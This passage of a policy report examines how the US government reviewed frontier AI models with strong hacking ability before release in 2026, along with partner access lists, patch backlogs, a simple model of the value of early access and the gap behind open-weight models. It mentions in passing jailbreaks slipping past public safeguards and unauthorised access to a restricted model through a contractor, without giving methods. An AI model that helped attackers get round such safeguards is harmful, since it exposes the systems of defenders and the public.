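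Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court. A developer whose preview lasted more than 30 days could not sue on the basis of the order, and neither could a bank that officials kept off the partner list. Developers can, however, refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers refuse, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers.

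### GPT-5.6 from request to release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a version of this process before officials had finished designing it. Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and that of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to limit a model ahead of its release. The request did not surprise OpenAI, which had been showing officials the model since before the 12 June directive against Anthropic. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

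OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June. A source familiar with the situation said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Two days later OpenAI opened a limited preview of all three sizes of the model: the flagship Sol, the mid-range Terra and the cheapest, Luna. About 20 customers had access at first, and OpenAI did not name them. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that they reached the models through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

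Accounts differ on who chose the 20 partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). In a memo to staff, quoted by Park in *The Federal Gate*, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sends names and the government gives feedback. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI drops any name that officials dislike. Anthropic had dropped SK Telecom in this way, immediately and without any threat, so "feedback" from the White House probably works much like a veto.

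OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, companies, cyber-defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the surest way to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI's objection partly uses the defenders-first argument against the government, since most of the people who repair software were not among the 20.

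During the preview, CAISI, Commerce's testing body, tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reports that a source said on Tuesday 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release all three models publicly on Thursday 9 July. The preview lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had predicted in his memo.

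The White House denied having cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. The official was right about the law, since no statute or published rule required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI, which had said it disliked the arrangement, still kept a finished product from paying customers for two weeks and announced the launch on the day it reportedly received approval. It had also just seen Commerce force a competitor's models offline, and a company in that position would treat an official's silence as a refusal.

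Some of the delay might have happened anyway. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the public launch, and it cited its own uncertainty about the model as a reason for a phased release. But OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the government was restricting, one level below "Critical," its highest level of cyber risk. In tests on the Firefox browser and on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete working attack unaided.

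The offices involved also differed from those Trump had put in charge. His order has the NSA set the threshold and the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security run the system. In the public accounts of GPT-5.6, two White House offices made the request, Lutnick handled the talks and his department ran the tests. The difference may reflect haste, because the benchmark and the framework were not due until 1 August.

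### A framework that companies could read but not copy

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been finished by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many observers had expected the framework to be published. The official said the White House was not going to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified.

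Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. They could not scan or photograph the document, so they have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

What outsiders know of the contents comes mainly from people who were briefed on those meetings, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August:

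- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of either condition.
- During the government's 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
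- Open-weight models are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them once they are out.

This definition is much looser than the one in the order, which depends on a measured score. One of Axios' sources summed up the officials' message as being that companies know when they are making a new frontier model. The two definitions can work together if developers use the loose one only to judge when to come forward and the NSA's benchmark determines the rest. That is workable for three companies that have been talking to officials for months, but much harder for a newcomer. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the process.

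The exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it after release, but nobody can restrict an open-weight model once it is released. The 30-day preview before release, while the developer still has the only copy, is therefore the last chance to find a problem in an open-weight model and act on it.

Officials also encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the public release. Testers then see the safeguards that customers will face, which they would not see in an early version. But a late preview leaves little time to fix a serious problem without postponing the launch, and it does not cover the developer's own use of the model in the preceding months, which is when the intrusion at Hugging Face happened. According to Axios, the framework has no process for companies to report such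 incidents publicly, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

In August, officials had told companies to expect a public event about the framework later that month, but CBS News found the text still unpublished on 10 September. Reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in September how the government's testing worked. He called it "a very good partnership" but declined to give details because he did not want to misstate the nuances.

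### Getting on the partner list

Under the order, developers "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select the partners who get early access. The order gives no criteria beyond its stated aims of secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Another part of the order suggests whom Trump had in mind. It directs CISA to make it easier for federal agencies, states, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The publicly named partners, however, are mostly large technology companies, security firms and banks, which had the engineers to use such a model immediately.

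By mid-July, the partner lists of two existing programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle, according to Constantin, relaying CNBC. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America, and reported widespread confusion about the programme. Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be, or whether foreign governments could qualify (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

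The developers' programmes give applicants more information. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes Fairwind, which Google launched in September for government agencies, cloud customers and security companies. An organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team. Google then checks its security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. A successful applicant may give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. It must track which employees use the model and may not share or resell access.

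These conditions address a weakness of a government list, which is that approving the right organisations is of limited use if their access then spreads. The people who got into Mythos in April reportedly did so partly through a contractor. Applicants can also read Google's conditions and prepare to meet them, which they cannot do with the government's. A company that wants early access to several models may have to satisfy each developer as well as the US government.

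### Releases since September

GPT-6 Astra was the first major test of the finished framework. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted the model to the government before release under the framework. But OpenAI presented the limits on access as its own decision. It had already delayed the model by some weeks, first by pausing training after the Hugging Face intrusion and then by taking time to strengthen the safeguards.

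Forlini (2026) reported on 1 September, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, that the first outside users with Astra's full cyber capabilities were a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the companies and said it would widen access once it was confident that the model helped defenders without helping attackers too much. On 3 September a larger set of organisations got a more restricted version. They included Daybreak customers, who could use it for common defensive tasks but not to develop exploits. By 8 September Astra was generally available on Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks.

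Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical", reached the public five days after its launch, while GPT-5.6, which OpenAI rated lower, took 13 days. Much of the official testing of GPT-5.6 took place during the preview, so the delay was visible to everyone. With Astra, it took place before the launch, and neither OpenAI nor the government has said how long it lasted. The shorter wait therefore does not necessarily mean the government had become more relaxed. There was also a reason besides security for the limited start. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that it gave the company time to add computing capacity for "a very large model".

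Google set stricter limits on Gemini 4 Argon, announcing on 30 September that it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that trusted cyber-defenders got the model first, without the cyber safeguards. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were next, but *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports no confirmed date for a general launch. Google announced the restriction as its own choice. Its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was also open only to selected users when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first in late October.

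Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with no waiting period for the public. As in June, the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. In its announcement, Anthropic presents this arrangement as its own, though under the promises it made in June, designated officials should have had access to both models before the release.

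OpenAI and Anthropic now mostly restrict access to particular abilities instead of whole models. The public gets a version with safeguards immediately or within days, while the strongest cyber functions are limited to approved organisations for as long as the developer chooses. This restricts ordinary customers much less than the limits on GPT-5.6 did. It may be harsher for a security team outside the approved group, because the GPT-5.6 preview was going to end within weeks, whereas the team can use Mythos 5.2 only if its application is accepted.

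## What a head start is worth to defenders

Developers and officials give only approved organisations access to the strongest cyber functions so that those organisations can fix software before attackers get a comparable model. Since April, they have found flaws much faster than anyone has fixed them. A few months of early access may therefore protect fewer machines than it seems to.

### From a discovered flaw to an installed patch

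OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme helps open-source projects repair their code. It divides the work into discovery, validation, severity review, disclosure, patch development, testing and deployment, according to The Hacker News (2026). Models have made discovery easy, but people still do much of the rest.

Someone must first reproduce a suspected flaw to confirm it, then judge how serious it is, because maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, cannot fix everything at once. The finder then tells the maintainers privately. They write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it, and whoever runs each affected machine has to install it. By convention, the finder waits to publish the details until 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner, so that users have time to update.

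Two flaws in the programming language PHP show how long this can take even when everyone agrees that the matter is urgent. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that PHP runs on roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. The flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August, using GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both flaws some weeks later. PHP's maintainers released patches on 21 October, seven to twelve weeks after Calif's discovery.

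By then attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws, with the first attempts on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Before a patch was available, Britain's NCSC and the European Union's cyber agency advised organisations to take systems offline. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did, and the dates are consistent with that. But the defenders' lead had run out by the time the patch was released.

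Many servers remained at risk after the patch was released, because they were running outdated versions of PHP and attackers soon stepped up their attempts. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for version 8.1 or older, so owners of those versions have to upgrade to a newer one to get the patch.

The harm in the first week was still small. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by 22 October (Constantin, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, 2026). Five days after the patch, CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reported that no public exploit worked reliably on a default installation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attackers did exploit the flaws, though not on a mass scale. The difficulty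 of the attack seems to have been the main protection for website owners, giving them time that the repair process had not.

Calif also said it used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. So one of the year's most serious discoveries did not depend on restricted access.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Organisations that repair their own code have done so quickly. Anthropic said that by 22 May about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the top two severity levels. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.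 Some of this speed did not require a restricted model. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning tool that ran on the public Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Open-source software has been much slower. Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what became of the findings, which stood as follows on 2 November:

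| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without outside review, so some of those may be false alarms. The other 1,862 came from the 6,009 confirmed flaws. That leaves about 4,100 confirmed findings that Anthropic had not yet reported, though some of these are duplicates or flaws that maintainers would not bother to fix. Outside firms had reviewed only one in six candidates, and Anthropic says this human review limits the pace.

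Reported flaws then wait for maintainers to patch them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the number of open reports rose from 1,500 to nearly 4,500. If maintainers continued to fix about three a day from a backlog of around 3,000, the average for that period, a typical report would wait some 900 days. That estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic misses some fixes that projects release without an announcement, and many of the reports are unvetted. But it is far longer than the two weeks that Anthropic gave in May as the average time to patch a serious bug. That average could only include bugs that already had a patch, and maintainers had by then patched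 75 of the 530 serious ones they knew about.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports from other people, and even a correct report takes time to read.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. The first objection was accurate in May and is only somewhat less accurate now that the patched share of reported flaws has risen from 6% to 12%. The second is partly unfair, since publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, and Anthropic has posted a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can check the details later.

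The security company VulnCheck published a more detailed audit nearly five months into Glasswing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Totals based on Claude's ratings, such as Anthropic's May estimate of 6,202 serious open-source flaws, are therefore probably too high. Garrity also found that Anthropic's public summary listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202.

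Garrity's doubts about Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings are real seem weaker. He points out that the ledger had more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. But fixes take a long time to appear, so it is better to compare withdrawals with all the findings in the ledger. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of 2,736, or 9%, which is about what you would expect if Anthropic's claim were true.

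All these counts cover only the steps up to a maintainer's release of a patch. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed, and it does not measure installation. Maintainers are known to have fixed 629 of the reported flaws, but that figure overstates the protection of the machines an attacker might target.

Both companies have started to assign people to the steps where work is backed up. In Patch the Planet, security engineers check findings before maintainers see them, then help write and test the patches. According to OpenAI, the security firm Trail of Bits committed its entire research organisation to the first phase. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a similar shift in June, from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them.

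### The federal clearinghouse

The government has its own scheme for the same problem. In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Under the text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning so that organisations do not duplicate each other's work, find and validate flaws, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. The administration launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes a system already receiving reports of flaws from several industries and coordinating checks on them.

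When several organisations run similar models over the same code, they waste effort on duplicate findings. Calif and Wiz both found the PHP flaws, and Garrity counted 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it. According to Jamison (2026), *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, CISA, which runs Gold Eagle's reporting side with the Treasury, introduced a tool in August that spots duplicate reports and helps to validate findings. The tool could save reviewers a good deal of repeated work.

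It does less for the later steps. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The order tells CISA to issue binding directives, but these apply only to the computers of civilian federal agencies, so a hospital or water company can leave a patch uninstalled. A clearinghouse also cannot write patches for a volunteer who has no time to do it.

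At launch the administration had not specified how it would protect the data. This omission matters because a central list of serious, unrepaired flaws is one of the most useful things an attacker could steal. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That alone would be useful, since thousands of reports are open and maintainers disagree with Claude about which ones are serious.

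The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes state and private schemes for sharing AI-found flaws that are emerging alongside Gold Eagle. If companies split their reports between Gold Eagle and these schemes, the duplicates will return unless they all compare their lists.

### Patches that break things

Owners could shorten the last step by installing patches immediately, but they have reasons to test first. On 17 November, an internal network used for classified communication went offline at the NSA, which has more security engineers than almost any other organization. The agency described this as scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the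 stakes*, Associated Press).

The other outages that month are weaker evidence. Microsoft traced its worldwide failure of 11 November partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had been deploying since the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The administration saw no sign that the outages were connected. They should not all be attributed to a rush to repair AI-found flaws, but the NSA case shows that rushing can do damage, and the Associated Press reports other limited outages and delays from the PHP work.

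Installing a bad patch prevents a possible break-in but causes a certain outage. For a bank or a hospital, the outage may be worse than the risk of a break-in, so it will test the patch first, and the flaw stays open during the test. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at creating patches as it is at exploiting bugs. As long as that is true, better models will speed up the attacker's work more than the slowest part of the defender's.

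### A simple model of the exclusivity window

The small calculation below, made for this report, illustrates when a head start is worthwhile. It uses round numbers so that it is easy to follow.

Suppose trusted partners hold a share c of all the systems that need repair. They start repairing when they get the AI model, and after t days the unpatched share of their systems has fallen to e^(−t/τ), where τ (tau) is the average number of days a system waits for its repair. After an exclusivity window of W days, the AI model becomes generally available and everybody else starts repairing at the same rate. Attackers can also use the model from that day, or they can obtain equal capability elsewhere on day L, so they are ready on day A, the smaller of W and L.

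The value of a head start to defenders depends on exposure, the number of days an average system spends unpatched while attackers are ready. If the developer releases the model to everyone immediately, attackers and defenders both start on day 0 and the average exposure is τ days.

With a window, partners have already repaired part of their systems by day A. Their average exposure falls from τ to τ·e^(−A/τ). Spread over all systems, the gain is

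**c·τ·(1 − e^(−A/τ))**

Outsiders neither gain nor lose as long as the window ends before attackers catch up, because they and the attackers get the model on the same day. But if W is longer than L, attackers are ready while outsiders are still waiting for the tool. Each outsider's system is then exposed for W − L extra days, and the loss over all systems is

**(1 − c)·(W − L)**

when W exceeds L, and otherwise zero.

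Take τ = 90 days, c = 0.3 and L = 180 days. (How large L really is needs evidence of its own.) Immediate release gives 90 days of exposure, and windows of different lengths compare with it as follows:

| Window (days) | Gain | Loss | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 0 | 82 |
| 90 | 17 | 0 | 73 |
| 180 | 23 | 0 | 67 |
| 270 | 23 | 63 | 130 |

The gain levels off because partners repair most of their systems early. Doubling the window from 90 to 180 days adds only six days to the gain. But after day 180, each further day of exclusivity adds 0.7 days of average exposure, which cancels the whole benefit in about 33 days.

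Nobody will know exactly when attackers catch up (day L), which makes long windows riskier than the table suggests. On day 90, extending the window by a day gains 0.11 days if attackers are still behind and loses 0.7 days if they have caught up. The extension is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that they have caught up is below about 14%. By day 180 that limit falls to about 5%, so a government that waits for clear evidence that attackers have caught up will end the window too late.

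Early access is worth very little to partners who can't repair the flaws it reveals, so the speed of repair matters as much as the length of the window. If systems get their patches in 14 days on average, a 90-day window removes 30% of the exposure, the maximum given the partners' share. If patches take 90 days on average, the same window removes 19%. If they take 900 days, the pace that Glasswing's open-source backlog suggests, it removes 3%.

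### Where the model is too simple

The calculation assumes that partners protect only their own systems, but many partners are software suppliers whose customers can install their patches without using the AI model. Anthropic chose partners for this reason. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

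If suppliers' patches covered half of the outsiders' systems, and those customers installed them as quickly as the partners did, c would in effect rise from 0.3 to 0.65. A 90-day window would then gain 37 days instead of 17. Even the 270-day window would come out 19 days ahead of immediate release, though that is still less than the 90-day window would gain. The best argument for a small programme is that 200 well-chosen organisations can protect a large share of the world's computers.

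But suppliers cannot patch everything. OpenAI lists wrong settings, weak authentication and staff accounts with too many permissions among the common weaknesses, and an organisation has to correct these itself. Updates to widely used software such as Firefox also do not fix flaws in custom-built software, such as a hospital's old records system.

Patches also help attackers find flaws, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what the supplier changed. Working out the flaw this way used to take skill and patience, but the Associated Press reports that Google found attackers using language models to do it. In the calculation, attackers are harmless until day A, but if a patch is published on day 20 of the window, everyone who has not installed it is in danger soon afterwards. If customers take 90 days on average to install it, they are exposed for about 90 days, as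 they would have been under immediate release, so the supplier's head start has not helped them with that flaw.

The head start is most reliable when the organisation that finds a flaw also runs the software. A cloud provider can repair its own servers before anyone outside knows about the flaw. Firefox comes close because most people let it update itself. The head start is least reliable for something like a web server running PHP 8.1 in a small company's back office.

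The third simplification is to treat general availability as the day attackers receive the full capability, when in fact developers add safeguards to the public version. If these safeguards worked perfectly and did not hinder defenders, attackers would have to wait until day L whatever the developer did. The window would then only delay outsiders, so it would be harmful from the first day. With the same numbers, average exposure would be 12 days with immediate release and 27 days with a 90-day window.

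Real safeguards let some jailbreaks through, and the classifiers that stop attackers also block defenders, as Fable 5's do during ordinary debugging. Still, the case for keeping a whole model from the public weakens as safeguards improve. This supports releasing public versions with safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly done since September.

### A narrow start or as many defenders as possible

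Ferren wants as many defenders as possible to have AI tools, even if some malicious users get them too. He argues that information security has long relied on openness, and that open-source software and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) make everyone safer even though they also expose weaknesses. Bug bounties don't fit his case well, because they usually involve telling the owner first and the public later, much as Glasswing does. His argument about time is better. Adversaries will eventually get comparable models, so defenders lose time every month that they could use one and don't.

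R Street takes a similar view and objects to choosing who gets early access. Large, well-known companies have had it, while smaller organisations, which also have systems to defend, have had to wait. In R Street's main example, a bank and an attacker have the same model, but the bank has an advantage because it can scan the source code it wrote, which the attacker cannot see. That advantage doesn't extend to open-source components, which both sides can read, or to products the bank buys, which it may be unable to scan or repair.

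R Street also relies on tests by Aisle, a company that sells vulnerability repair. All eight open-weight models tested detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos, including a tiny model that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). If attackers already have this ability, restricting it only hurts defenders. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, so they did not have to search for it. The test shows that small models can recognise such a flaw when given the code that contains it, but it is much weaker evidence that they could find the flaw in a whole operating system or turn it into a working attack.

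The suspension in June was an unplanned test of how losing the tools affects defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, who said that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defensive procedures, and that the halt interrupted this work. By then more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, had signed the letter asking the administration to lift the ban. The newest partners had lost the most in relative terms, because Anthropic had announced the expansion to power, water and healthcare organisations only ten days earlier, and each had to pass a security check before getting access.

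The direct loss of repairs was probably modest. Approved American organisations were without Mythos 5 for two weeks. In the calculation above, a gap of that length reduces the gain from a 90-day window by less than two days, even if all repair stops. Repair could have continued, because other capable models stayed available and many organisations already had more findings than they could fix. Gloster did not quantify the damage.

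Uncertainty may have done more harm. A security team has to build its procedures around a tool, train people and get managers to accept the changes, and it has less reason to do this if it could suddenly lose access. Gloster also warned that a rule about nationality splits teams, since engineers and researchers at security companies often are not US citizens, and that it pushes people towards workarounds that nobody can see. An anonymous lawyer quoted in the same article expected developers to become less willing to cooperate with government testing. Counting unpatched systems would miss these harms, which last longer than two weeks.

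The evidence favours giving the model to a small group first, if that period is short and the group can repair widely used code. For shared open-source software, giving many more people access at once would mostly produce more reports for the same overworked maintainers, unless the new users also help with the repairs. Owners of private code, however, can both find and fix their own flaws, as companies using Claude Security have quickly done, and nobody else will do it for them. For these owners Ferren and R Street are right, and each month of waiting leaves flaws in their code that no partner's patch will fix.

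Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had about 200 partners at the time.

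## How long the head start lasts

Anthropic's partners keep their advantage only until attackers have a comparable model. The estimate of the head start's value assumed this would take 180 days. Attackers can get one in several ways. Someone may publish an equally good open-weight model, or a rival developer may build one and guard it less carefully. A competitor may train on the restricted model's answers, a thief may steal an account or the weights, and users may get around the safeguards on the public version. The head start ends as soon as one of these routes works.

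### Measuring the open-weight gap

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the earliest closed model that did as well on the same tests and counting the time between the two. The result depends heavily on which tests they use.

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate cyber tasks, which ranged from some suitable for a technically minded beginner to some for a specialist with ten years' experience. It also ran the models on its cyber ranges, including The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well on the separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the ranges it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives more weight to the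 separate tasks, partly because a model can stall on a range through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

Epoch AI combines test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has a version for cyber skills. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the cyber version to place GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models' general ability using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

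Two other estimates of the gap in general ability are close to Raschka's. Epoch AI averaged the gap since January, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated it from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
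| Barry, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best models since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | Several | about 4.4 months |

Timing explains part of the difference between Barry's figure and Raschka's. Barry measured the gap before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which early benchmark results suggest may be better at hacking than GLM-5.3, so the cyber gap may have narrowed since. But timing can't be the main reason, because Epoch AI uses the same kind of index for both abilities and still finds a longer gap in cyber. Open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking than at most other things, perhaps because a serious attack takes many dependent steps. GLM-5.2 did worse on AISI's ranges, which test the ability to complete such a series of steps, than on the separate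 tasks.

The measured gap also depends on whether the tests are public or private, since developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong analyzing 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Measurements that rely on public tests may therefore understate the gap.

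Raschka also measures from a closed model's public release, although trusted partners get access sooner. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo came out on 1 December with the score that Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, on 9 June. By 9 June, Glasswing partners had already had Mythos Preview for nine weeks, so counting from public release understates their head start.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 15 days after Fable 5 came back online and a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. On Arena, a site that ranks models, K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding and tied with Sol in the general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 also cost much less than either model. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* concluded that the gap between open and closed models, or between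 Chinese and American ones, had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. Raschka later put it at 95 days, counted from the publication of K3's weights.

Moonshot's promise to let anyone download K3, a model that came close to Fable 5, embarrassed Washington because the Commerce Department had just kept Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts K3 with Dario Amodei's remark ten weeks earlier that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3's skill at building web pages doesn't refute his estimate, because breaking into networks is a different skill. Barry's October figure for GLM-5.3 falls at the lower end of Amodei's range.

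GLM-5.3 is the more relevant model for cybersecurity because Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. On 14 August the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This was a staged release like Anthropic's, but far shorter. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Baptista and Chen report that the company presented the launch as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Ferren and R Street make much the same argument in Washington.

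Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". If they are right that GLM-5.3 ended the head start, Glasswing's original partners had a little under five months, from 7 April to the end of August.

Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up with Mythos Preview. In tests by the security research firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model but still short of the leading models. Counting back Barry's six to seven months from August also gives a date at the beginning of the year, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai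 and has an interest in drawing attention to the dangers of open weights, but it had little to gain from announcing that its partners' advantage was over.

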